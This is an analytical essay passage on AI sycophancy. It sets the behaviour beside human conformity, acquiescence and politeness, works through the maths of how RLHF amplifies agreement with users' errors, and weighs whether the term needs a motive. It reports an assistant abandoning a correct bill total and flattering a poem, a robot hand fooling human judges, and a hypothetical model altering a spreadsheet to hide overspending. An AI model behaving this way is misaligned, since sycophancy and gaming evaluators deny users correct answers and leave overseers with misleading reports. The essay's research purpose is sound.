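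Each of those conditions had only 13 to 15 students, and the gap between 7.08 and 5.92 is not large. Many of the students behind partitions hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous. Team members may also have trusted one another's eyesight more because everyone had a reason to try hard, which would be informational influence. But the experiment did establish a method for distinguishing two processes that produce the same wrong answer, which is to change something that should affect only one of them and see whether the errors change.

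The assistant's £272 for the bill can be explained in two ways. Ruth's remark that the total looked wrong is some evidence, since she might know about a discount, and the model may have given such remarks too much weight, which would be an informational mistake. Or training may have made it more likely to yield to anyone who sounds displeased. That would be closer to normative influence, though there is no evidence that the model wants to be liked. To test this, a researcher could have one user object as a qualified accountant and another object in tears. If the model yielded more to the accountant, that would favour the informational explanation.

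Deutsch and Gerard remarked that informational influence does not need a human source, and that a person might defer in the same way to a "measuring or computing machine". When a language model capitulates, the machine defers to the person instead.

Asch's results on group size make capitulation look less like his students' behaviour than it first appears. Ruth was one person, and she didn't propose a different total. Asch's subjects erred only 3.6 per cent of the time when one person contradicted them, compared with 13.6 per cent for two opponents and 31.8 per cent for three. Adding more opponents after that made little difference.

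The other result is that commitment reduced conformity. Deutsch and Gerard's students behind the partitions averaged 5.92 errors, but only 1.37 when they first wrote their own answer on paper, and 3.90 when they wrote it on a pad they could wipe clean. People seem to want to stand by what they have put on record. Any model that capitulates has also put its answer on record first. The assistant had already given the figure of £282 when Ruth objected, yet it gave way at once.

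### Acquiescence

Some agreement has little to do with the other person's opinion. In 1942 the psychologist Lee Cronbach, studying true-false tests, described students who tended to mark "true" when unsure, which he called acquiescence. Such students do well on true statements and badly on false ones, whatever the subject. Survey researchers later used the word for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says.

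The usual way to detect acquiescence is to reverse the statement. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a well-known case in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Interviewers asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60 per cent of the first group and 57 per cent of the second agreed.

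The two results cannot both reflect people's views about crime. If everyone had answered according to the statement's content, the two percentages would have added up to at most 100. They add up to about 117, so at least 17 per cent of people would apparently have agreed with whichever version they heard.

Even a habit as simple as acquiescence has competing explanations. Some researchers have attributed it to deference, because a polite person may not like to contradict an interviewer. Jon Krosnick and others have attributed it to effort, since agreeing is easier than searching for reasons to disagree, but either cause would produce the same answers.

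Language models can show the same pattern. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires and found that the models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, for instance that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The questionnaires contained no user opinion that the models could have echoed. A model that agrees with everything will also agree with a user's mistakes, so a test that contains only false claims by users will count acquiescence as sycophantic agreement. Including true and reversed claims helps to separate the two.

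The reply about Dana differs from acquiescence because it followed what Ruth would have liked to hear rather than the wording of her question. Ruth asked whether leaving her friend out was wrong, and her assistant told her, in effect, no. An assistant that merely tended to say yes would have told her that it was wrong. If she had asked whether her behaviour was all right, her assistant's tendency to reassure would have produced a yes.

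### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "On Face-Work" (1955) is more useful for understanding Dana. It defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the way he presents himself in an encounter. People work to keep up their own face and usually each other's. When a guest knocks over a glass, for example, the host says it was badly placed. Both know roughly what is going on, and neither needs a motive beyond keeping the evening pleasant.

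The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned this into a theory of politeness, first published in 1978. They divided face in two. Positive face is the wish to have others approve of what one is and wants. Negative face is the wish to be free from interference. Criticism threatens the positive kind, and orders and requests threaten the negative kind. How serious the threat is depends on three things:

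seriousness of the threat = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + how great an imposition the act is in that culture

As the total rises, people move from plain speech to softened speech, then to hints, and finally to silence. A woman might tell her sister that a poem is dull, tell a colleague that it has some lovely moments, and say nothing about it to her new boss. Her opinion of the poem is the same each time. Critics have questioned the theory's claim to be universal, and scholars of Japanese in particular have objected that negative face reflects a Western idea of the independent individual.

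In 1996, Bella DePaulo and Kathy Bell tested a situation very like Ruth's poem. Participants discussed paintings they liked and disliked with an art student, who had painted some of them. Even when the researchers urged them to be honest, participants were not completely honest with the student about the student's own work. They told some outright lies, but more often they stalled, or mentioned a painting's good points and left out the bad ones. They still conveyed which of the student's paintings they liked better.

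An attentive artist could learn something from the participants' politeness, which matters for the comparison with Ruth's assistant. If a model calls every poem brilliant, its praise contains no information about the poem. A model that uses fainter compliments for weak poems is doing something closer to what people do.

The concept of face, on which Cheng and colleagues built *ELEPHANT*, fits many of the replies that researchers call social sycophancy. It explains why an indirect answer can be grouped with an approving one, since both spare the user's feelings. It also fits the assistant's treatment of Dana, whose feelings were not at stake because she was not part of the conversation.

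But human face-work is mutual. Goffman's host protects his guest partly because he has a face of his own and may need the same kindness later. Brown and Levinson count an apology as damage to the speaker's own face, but nobody has shown that the assistant suffered any such damage when it apologised to Ruth for the confusion over the bill. It is also unclear what values to use in their sum for an assistant and its user. The two are strangers and the user gives the instructions, but we can't tell from the model's polite tone whether it represents that as a difference in status.

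### Similar agreement, different processes

The table sets out the comparison. Conformity has two rows because of Deutsch and Gerard's distinction.

| Process | What distinguishes it in people | What language models share | What they lack, or have not been shown to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Praise, agreement or favours meant to make a particular person like the speaker | Praise and agreement adjusted to the user | A goal of being liked, a private opinion held back, a reward that the user can give later |
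| Conformity in order to be liked | More yielding when people feel they belong to a group, less when nobody can identify them | Abandoning correct answers after an objection | Fear of ridicule, a sense of obligation to others |
| Conformity because others may be right | Treating other people's answers as evidence | Changing an answer when a user disputes it | A demonstrated judgement that the user is likely to know better |
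| Acquiescence | Agreeing with a statement and also with its opposite | The same pattern on questionnaires | Tiredness, deference to an interviewer |
| Face-work | Softening or leaving out criticism of someone who is present | Reassurance, indirectness, acceptance of the user's version of events | A face of its own, a status difference that it responds to, a lasting relationship |

The last column lists open questions as well as differences. For example, some assistants store notes about a user from one conversation to the next, but that doesn't show that they have anything to gain or lose from the relationship, as a manager does after years with the same chief executive.

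Psychologists therefore already attribute similar-looking agreement to several processes. Someone who says "yes, you're right" may want a promotion, dread an argument, be persuaded, have answered without listening to the question, or be sparing a friend's feelings. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) start from the same observation in *Gotta Catch them all*, where they search for personality-based modes of sycophancy inside a model, although they acknowledge that psychologists have no established classification that matches their three modes. It would be a mistake to assume that models have the human processes, or that a model must have only one process because its replies all sound alike.

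Of the processes in the table, only ingratiation gives a strong reason to expect both praise and agreement from the same person. A manager does both because he wants the chief executive to like him, which explains why managers' flattery and agreement rose and fell together in Westphal and Stern's survey. Researchers who group a model's praise with its capitulation have borrowed that grouping from human behaviour, usually without claiming that the model has the same goal. They need another reason to expect the two behaviours to go together, or evidence that they do.

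## What engineering contributes: proxy objectives, flattering interfaces and complacency

Engineers had no established concept of sycophancy either, and the word "sycophant" appears only occasionally in engineering, for instance as the name of a calendar program. But they did have a possible explanation for the behavior. A machine trained to score well on a measure will often do so in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, which engineers call specification gaming. If agreeing with users and praising them both earn high scores, a model could learn to do both without wanting anyone to like it.

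### When a measure becomes a target

Specification gaming starts with a proxy objective, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. Suppose a call centre wants to solve its callers' problems. Call length is easier to record, so the manager pays a bonus for short calls. Calls get shorter because some staff solve problems faster and others hang up on difficult callers.

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, made the general point that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Short calls may well have been a sign of solved problems before the bonus, but the bonus gave staff a reason to shorten calls in other ways. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

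A computer program can also score well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

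A case from 2017 is closer to sycophancy because the score came from people. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to pick up an object, and human evaluators judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

In RLHF, developers want correct and useful answers, and they use raters' choices as a proxy. As with the robot, a response that agrees with a user's mistake can win a comparison because the person judging it cannot see, or does not notice, what is wrong.

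### From 10 per cent to 87 per cent

An invented example shows how much a small weakness in the proxy can matter. Users tell an assistant that six times 47 is 272, or make a similar mistake, and raters compare a response that agrees with one that corrects the error. Raters notice the error 40 per cent of the time, and when they do, they choose the correction. Otherwise they choose the agreeing response, which is more pleasant to read, so it wins 60 per cent of the comparisons.

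Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this kind of situation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and the formulas here are theirs in slightly different notation. Let r(agree) and r(correct) be the scores that the preference model gives to the two responses, and let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. Solving the logistic formula for the difference between the scores gives:

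r(agree) − r(correct) = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The next step is to train the assistant on these scores. Developers usually don't let it chase the score without limit, because it could drift into strange text that the preference model happens to rate highly. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the assistant is trained to maximise:

average score − w × KL(new model, starting model)

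KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight, w, sets how much each unit of movement costs. (Shapira and colleagues use β for 1/w, so a weight of 0.1 is a β of 10.) For each possible response y, the best solution is:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/w) / Z

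Here r(y) is the score of the response, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for the agreeing response by the formula for the correcting one removes Z:

new odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^((r(agree) − r(correct))/w)

With w at 0.1, the last term is e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the assistant agreed with 10 per cent of errors before training, its odds of agreeing were 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 58 gives odds of about 6.4, or a probability of 87 per cent.

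The raters preferred agreement 60 per cent of the time, but the assistant now agrees 87 per cent of the time. Training does not copy the raters' proportions. It favours whichever response scores higher, and how strongly it does so depends on the penalty:

| Penalty weight | Odds of agreeing are multiplied by | Errors the assistant agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
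| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

The result also depends heavily on how many errors the raters notice. If they noticed half, the two responses would score the same and the assistant's agreement rate would stay at 10 per cent. If they noticed 60 per cent, the same training would cut it to about 0.2 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. An assistant that began by agreeing with one error in 10,000 would end up agreeing with about one in 175, even with these careless raters.

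So far, every agreeing response has had the same score, but in practice some are more convincing than others. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses are plausible and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while one in ten is crass and wins only 1 per cent of the time. The average score for agreement is then slightly below the score for correction, so very gentle training would make agreement rarer. But training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would still raise the rate of agreement to about 85 per cent, because it would almost eliminate the crass responses and greatly increase the plausible ones, which raters find hardest to catch.

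All this assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither. Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

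They also tested generating several responses and keeping the one that scores highest. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on prompts where the scores favoured it and rarer on the others, so optimising for the score can reduce sycophantic agreement as well as increase it.

### Is it a mistake in the score?

The assistant in the example is gaming its specification if the objective was to give correct answers, because the raters' choices were then a faulty proxy and the assistant exploited the fault. If the objective was instead to give the answers that raters prefer, the assistant did what it was trained to do.

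Shapira and colleagues distinguish rewards based on automatic checks from rewards learned from people's choices. When a program checks answers, for example by testing code, a reward that favours wrong answers is a specification failure, because a correct checker would have rejected those answers. When the reward is learned from people's choices, a preference for agreement may accurately reflect what they chose, so there may be nothing wrong with the preference model.

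*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on preference comparisons. Asking "which response is better?" reduces everything a rater values to a single choice, and agreement with the user still influences that choice because it tends to go along with apparent quality. On this view, no amount of preference data can solve the problem.

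That is right about the amount of data, since a million more comparisons by the raters in the example would only measure the gap of 0.41 more precisely. But comparisons don't have to produce sycophancy. Raters who caught 60 per cent of the errors would have trained almost all of it out of the assistant by answering the same question. The correction also scored higher on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested.

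The raters in the example chose agreement because they missed the error. Shapira and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Raters may favour a response because it seems supportive or spares the user's feelings, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may favour it because they share the user's misconception.

One could separate these explanations by comparing raters who judge replies to their own questions with raters who judge replies to other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the first arrangement produces more sycophantic models, because a rater who wrote the question is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. But if the agreeing response wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, the gap is 0.41 whether the raters were inattentive, kind or misinformed. An assistant could therefore learn to agree with users from raters who didn't want to be flattered.

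### Computers that flatter

Researchers who study how people use computers have asked what flattery does to the person who receives it. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe taking a finding about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer, and running the experiment again. One of the findings they used was that people like praise even when they haven't earned it.

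Fogg and Nass (1997) report the flattery experiment in *Silicon sycophants*. Chiasson (2004), in a thesis on how children respond to computers, describes the procedure and identifies the 41 subjects as students. In each of twelve rounds, the student thought of an animal and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. It usually guessed wrong and then asked the student to suggest a question that would help next time.

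After each suggestion, one group of students saw only an invitation to start the next round, while the other two groups saw praise. The experimenters had told one of the praised groups that the computer based its feedback on a comparison with hundreds of other players, and had told the other that the feedback was random. Fogg and Nass called the first kind "sincere praise" and the second "flattery".

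The flattered students felt better than those who received no praise, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer and the interaction, even though they knew the compliments meant nothing. The students who received "sincere" praise responded much as the flattered ones did, but with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of praise.

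It is less clear who is susceptible. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, describe a later experiment in which only experienced computer users responded to flattery from a computer as people respond to flattery from each other. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite. Johnson and Gardner suggest that experienced users pay less conscious attention to what they are doing and so react automatically, but they acknowledge having very little evidence on this.

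The computer in the 1997 experiment was a sycophant in an unusual sense, because its praise was insincere only when students believed it wasn't based on an evaluation of their questions. By Chiasson's account, only the instructions separated sincere praise from flattery, so the same program's praise counted as sincere for one student and as flattery for the next. The program had no opinion of the students' questions in either case.

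In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) locates the missing motive in people. He argues that machines have no intentions, so a computer counts as persuasive only if the people who make it, distribute it or choose to use it intend it to change someone's attitudes or behaviour. In one of his examples, a character in a children's program encourages users to eat fruit and vegetables and praises them when they do. The program's makers planned that praise, whereas nobody had to plan the agreement in the worked example, which arose from a slight bias in the raters' choices.

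People can also flatter machines. In another experiment, Reeves and Nass had 22 people take a lesson from a computer, which then announced that it had done a great job. Half evaluated it on the same computer and half on a different one across the room. Those who used the same computer gave it better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and later insisted that they would never be polite to a machine. Reeves and Nass advised companies not to let a product collect its own reviews. Chat assistants often collect theirs through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, so some of the approval they receive may be politeness.

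*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with sycophantic replies about personal conflicts, which are closer to what Ruth's assistant told her about Dana. An earlier version, Cheng (2025), describes two studies, one using hypothetical disputes and one in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. In both, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Fogg and Nass had measured only how students felt about themselves, the game and the computer, but here the replies also affected the person who might have received the apology.

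### A calendar named Sycophant

Sycophant was a calendar program at the University of Nevada, Reno, that learned how its users liked to be reminded of things. Louis (2004) listed it on a web page as "a context learning calendar". It detected movement with a webcam and speech with a microphone, then chose a pop-up window, a spoken alarm, both or neither. Shankar (2008) extended it to a media player in a dissertation also called *Sycophant*.

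*User-Context for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Shankar, Louis and colleagues, 2007) tested the calendar on ten graduate students, who read articles while it interrupted them with hints. Each time, the students told it which kind of alarm they would have preferred. The best of four learning methods predicted their preference 88 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for always guessing the most common choice. When the researchers withheld information about who the user was and what was happening nearby, the same method's accuracy fell to 31 per cent.

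Sycophant adapted to each user, and adapted better when it could identify the user. Few people would object to this, because a preference for pop-ups over spoken alarms can't be wrong. The name would be a criticism if the program had learned that a user disliked early meetings and started listing a nine o'clock meeting at ten. Predicting what someone would like is a fault only when the answer should depend on something else, such as the actual time of the meeting.

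### Complacent people

Sycophancy is easy to confuse with automation complacency, a well-established concept among engineers who study the safety of automated systems. Automation complacency is the failure to check an automated system as carefully as one should, typically because it has worked well so far. A pilot who has flown for months with a reliable warning system may stop looking at the instruments it monitors and miss a fault that the system fails to report.

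In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when an automated task competes with other tasks for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people follow an automated system's bad advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

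Complacency is a failing in the human operator, whereas sycophancy is a property of the system. A proposal to call the models themselves complacent uses the word differently. Either failing can occur without the other. The pilot can be complacent about a warning system that doesn't adjust its output to please anyone. When Ruth questioned the £282, she was checking the assistant's work, so she was not complacent, but the assistant gave in to her. If she had accepted whatever total it gave, she would have been complacent, and there would have been no objection for the assistant to give in to.

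The two can still make each other worse. People often discover that a system is unreliable when it contradicts something they know. An assistant that goes along with its users' mistakes contradicts them less often, so they have less reason to start checking its answers. Complacency may also affect the training data. The raters in the worked example missed 60 per cent of the errors, and tired people judging hundreds of mostly correct responses might well do the same. Their complacency would then have helped to make the assistant sycophantic.

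### Failures with nobody to please

The mathematics of the worked example has nothing to do with agreement in particular. Shapira and colleagues prove their main result for any behaviour that one can measure in a response. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(g, e^(r/w)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses to a prompt. It is positive if responses that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(r/w), and therefore higher scores, with the highest scores counting most. Z is the average of e^(r/w) over the same responses. If g stands for agreeing with an error, the formula gives the rise from 10 to 87 per cent. But g could also stand for a behaviour that nobody would call sycophancy, such as using bullet points. If raters chose the response with bullet points 60 per cent of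 the time, the same training would fill the assistant's answers with them.

The formula also gives less reason to expect agreement and praise to occur together, because each behaviour has its own covariance with the score, and one can be positive while the other is negative. Raters who are good at arithmetic and like compliments would produce an assistant that corrected Ruth's sum but still called her poem brilliant.

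A remedy aimed at the score would also have to treat them separately. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false claim. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.41 would be just enough to keep the assistant at 10 per cent. But the penalty depends on a detector for such agreement, which would not flag the praise for the poem, because Ruth had made no claim about it.

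Specification gaming doesn't require someone to please, whereas sycophancy does, as most people use the word. The boat in *CoastRunners* circled its lagoon for points that the game awarded automatically. The robot hand deceived a human judge, but it did so by blocking the view, without agreeing with or complimenting anyone.

Flattery can also occur without specification gaming. Fogg and Nass built the program in the Animal Game to praise students, so its praise met the specification. If a company deliberately trained its chatbot to call every poem brilliant, the chatbot would be sycophantic without any engineering fault.

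## Does the word require a motive?

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that no language model is a sycophant, however much it flatters its users. Their argument is short:

1. A sycophant fawns on someone important in order to gain an advantage.
2. Language models have no interests, no social aims and no concept of advantage.
3. So no language model is a sycophant.

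They accept that chatbots reassure people and agree with them too readily, but they want to call this "complacency", meaning a tendency not to question what the user says, look for corrective information or resist rewards that favour agreement. Developers and executives can still be sycophants, because people have motives.

If both premises are true, "sycophantic" is the wrong word. But Germani and Spitale still need a separate argument that "complacent" is the right one.

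### Flattery without a motive

Dictionaries only partly support the claim that sycophancy involves seeking an advantage. Germani and Spitale cite the Cambridge Dictionary, but in the Cambridge definition that Rehani and colleagues reproduce, people praise the powerful "usually" to get some advantage from them. Merriam-Webster defines sycophancy as obsequious flattery and mentions self-interest only under "sycophant".

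Germani and Spitale also point out that the word always described a person acting for a purpose, even as its meaning moved from false accuser to flatterer. But until recently only people could make accusations or give compliments, so the history can't settle what to call a machine that does.

In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of people who are too agreeable. The obsequious person praises everything and opposes nothing without an ulterior motive, while the flatterer does so for money or the things money buys. So a person can fawn without seeking an advantage, although Aristotle's obsequious people still have a kind of aim, since they think they have a duty not to cause pain.

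*Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008) defines flattery as excessive praise meant to win the favour of the person praised. Even a true compliment is flattery if it has that purpose, and a false one without it may be mere tact. Some flatterers want only attention and appreciation, and some are unaware of their own reasons. This suggests that a better premise for Germani and Spitale would be that sycophancy requires some purpose, but not necessarily a calculated or selfish one.

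Yet part of Eylon and Heyd's objection to flattery doesn't depend on purpose. They argue that a flatterer's compliment conveys no knowledge, because the flatterer might just as well have given a false one. Likewise, if an assistant calls every poem brilliant, Ruth learns nothing about hers from the compliment, whatever produced it.

Researchers can also apply the word to what a model writes without assuming any intention, as Ye and colleagues do. In their survey, 106 experts rated 24 descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back received the highest average rating, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. None of the descriptions mentioned a motive, so the experts could evidently apply the word without being told one. The survey doesn't show that they think motives are irrelevant,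 because no two descriptions differed only in motive.

Anthropic's automatic classifier also assessed only what Claude wrote, so counting sycophantic conversations required no theory of Claude's motives. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality.

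Technical fields often borrow a word for a human failing and drop the motive. Computer scientists call an algorithm "greedy" if it always takes the best immediate step, and nobody supposes that it wants anything. It is harder to drop the motive from "sycophancy" because the word has no agreed definition, whereas "greedy" has an exact one in computer science, and because chatbots sound like people. California's purchasing law, for example, defines sycophancy partly by its "primary purpose".

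### Something that works like an aim

Germani and Spitale treat it as obvious that models have no aims, writing that they merely generate outputs shaped by optimisation and statistical patterning. But that describes how the behaviour arises, and it doesn't by itself rule out aims, just as describing people's neurons wouldn't rule out aims in people. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that disputes about whether models have human-like capacities stem from deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

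Some theories define desire only by how a system behaves. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of theories and concludes that almost all of them would allow language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) to have desires. On one of these theories, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a system desires a result when it tends to do whatever would produce that result if its beliefs were true. The definition doesn't mention feelings or consciousness.

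The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question of whether such desires are real by calling them "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that some philosophers define belief and desire by how a system's behaviour can be interpreted, and that Chalmers uses this definition only for "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". Congdon's example is that Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

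Germani and Spitale could accept that models have quasi-desires but deny them real ones. They would then have to argue that sycophancy requires real desires, which is harder to defend because a quasi-desire for approval could produce the same replies and do the same damage.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern in an AI system that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to some result. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that earn reward. Describing a system this way is meant to predict what it does, without implying that anything inside it looks like a motivation. The definition is broad enough to include even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code, so it is more useful to ask which motivation a model has than whether it has one.

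A model rewarded for pleasing people might pursue their approval, pursue the reward itself, or have no general aim, only a collection of habits that happened to earn reward. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls such a collection a "kludge" and lists saying sycophantic things to the user as one possible component. Models of all three kinds could behave identically in training.

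Stalnaker's definition suggests that we can tell an aim from a habit by changing what the model believes about how to please someone. Suppose Ruth had mentioned earlier in the conversation that she distrusts compliments, and that her happiest memory of school is of a teacher's scathing criticism of her essays. An assistant with something like an aim of pleasing her would now criticise the poem, perhaps more harshly than it deserved, while one with a habit of praising poems would still call it brilliant. The information has to come up in passing, because any obedient assistant would criticise the poem harshly if Ruth asked it to.

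One such result would prove little. The researcher would want to see the same flexibility with bills and friendships, and to know what the assistant does when one way of pleasing Ruth is unavailable, such as whether it would raise the poem's mark if it could give only a mark out of ten. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations, but they find the evidence on stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

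*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) measures the trade-off between informing people and pleasing them. It uses a mathematical model of human politeness, which estimates how much weight a speaker gives to informing the listener, to making the listener feel good and to how the speaker comes across. The researchers instructed language models to play an assistant whose goal was to please people, not to inform them. Every family of models shifted to the pattern the researchers had predicted for sycophancy, with high weight on seeming kind and low weight on both informing the listener and actually being kind. Because the researchers gave the models this goal, the experiment doesn't show that assistants have it by default.

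### Is Ruth's assistant complacent?

"Complacent" describes the reply about Dana fairly well, because the assistant accepted Ruth's version of events without asking how Dana might feel on finding out about the trip.

"Complacent" is a poor description of what happened with the bill. Complacent people are satisfied with themselves, so a complacent bookkeeper who is told that a total looks wrong says it's fine and doesn't check. A complacent assistant would have stood by £282, but Ruth's gave up that correct answer at the first sign of doubt.

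Complacency also doesn't fully describe the poem example. Saying nothing about a tired rhyme could be complacent, but telling the author that she has a born poet's ear is more than a failure to object. Germani and Spitale apply their word to the GPT-4o update, which they describe as "optimized for smiles, not substance", and say that the model took the simplest route by avoiding disagreement. But users noticed extravagant praise, and a model can avoid disagreement without praising anyone extravagantly.

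Complacency, a failure to check, also shouldn't depend on who made the mistake, whereas sycophantic agreement occurs because the user made the claim. One could test for this difference by attributing the same error to the user in one conversation and to a stranger in another. Vennemeyer and colleagues rule out ignorance as an explanation for the model's agreement with wrong answers by studying only questions that it answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

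Ye and colleagues distinguish models that contradict a correct answer to match a user's error from models that carry on without correcting a user's flawed premise. "Complacency" describes the second behaviour well, but using it for the whole subject would name the subject after the less studied behaviour. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered the first and only 11 the second.

Germani and Spitale argue that researchers can measure complacency but not sycophancy, because sycophancy presupposes motives. Their proposed measures include how often a model accepts false premises and how much its answers change with the user's framing. Sycophancy researchers already measure both. The behaviour becomes measurable when researchers define it by what the model writes, and they can do that under either name.

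They also point out that "complacency" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to please greatly", and that the French *complaisance* came to mean going along with people. The English word "complaisant", which means eager to please, is closer to that French sense. It would describe Ruth's assistant better than "complacent" does, but eagerness to please is a motive. Engineers also already use "complacency" for people who stop checking their machines.

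### Human words and human judges

Germani and Spitale cite Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng in support, but the pair take a more moderate position in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026). They consider human terms useful and don't want to abolish them. They argue that researchers rely on these terms too much and overlook approaches that have no human counterpart.

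To measure how common such language is, they used a program that replaces a word such as "model" with a pronoun and estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". In a large archive of research on language processing, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

Ibrahim and Cheng worry that the human label "sycophancy" encourages human remedies, such as prompts about independence or self-assertion. They also object that the label contains a judgement, because a reply counts as sycophantic only if it follows the prompt too closely to serve the user's goal. Following the prompt closely can also be useful, and they cite a method that uses a model's mirroring to help people clarify half-formed thoughts.

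Counting pronouns shows that human terms have spread, but not that they changed which remedies researchers tried. There is some evidence that the word "sycophancy" didn't. Shapira and colleagues used it and proposed a correction to the reward, while OpenAI used it and blamed its own handling of feedback. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves worked on *ELEPHANT*, which used the human concept of face to study replies that have no correct answer.

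Batzner and colleagues instead object that researchers don't ask people how the replies come across before saying that models seek approval. The common test of asking a model "Are you sure?", for example, doesn't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness, since a model might change its answer after any follow-up question. They suggest the neutral terms "agreeableness bias" and "response alignment" for such studies.

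Both names are less loaded than "sycophancy", but the first still compares models to people, because agreeableness is a human personality trait. "Response alignment" could also describe genuine agreement, and "alignment" already has another meaning in AI research. Neither name covers the praise for Ruth's poem, because she hadn't made a claim for the model to agree with.

Rehani and colleagues later ran three studies in which 877 participants in total read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The final questionnaire includes statements that the chatbot "appeared eager to please" and "prioritized getting in A's good graces", where A is the user. In the second study, chatbots instructed to agree and flatter averaged 3.82 out of 5 on these two statements and a third about flattery, compared with 2.17 for chatbots instructed to challenge the user.

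So people do see something like a motive in these replies, but that doesn't show that the model has one. Nor should people's impressions be the test of sycophancy. The participants were onlookers, and psychologists have found that people are slower to notice ingratiation when they are its target. If sycophancy had to be visible to the user, the most successful flattery wouldn't count, and neither would a wrong answer that the model gave to please a user who couldn't check it.

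### Blame, predictions and remedies

Germani and Spitale's main concern is that people who think of a model as a sycophant may blame the model, as if it were a character with faults, and forget the company that trained it. Germani and Spitale distinguish developers who make a model over-agreeable by accident from developers who exploit its agreeableness to keep users engaged.

That distinction matters, but it doesn't require a new word. The 42 attorneys general who complained about sycophantic outputs addressed their letter to developers. "Complacent" might even make a company look less responsible, because complacency sounds like an oversight. Germani and Spitale themselves suggest these replies may be "an economically rational design outcome", since disagreement can put customers off.

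Motive matters more for predicting what a model will do in new situations. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant manage the budget for the weekend, and it books a restaurant that costs too much. If it only has habits of giving in and praising, there is no particular reason to expect it to hide the overspending. But it might alter the spreadsheet if it has something like an aim of keeping her pleased, as Cotra imagined a journalism model fabricating interviews. The habits may also not stay separate. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to seek approval in simple interactions went on to seek reward more strategically.

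Ruth cannot tell which assistant she has by calling it "sycophantic" or "complacent." But a researcher who already accepts that models cannot have aims has little reason to find out.

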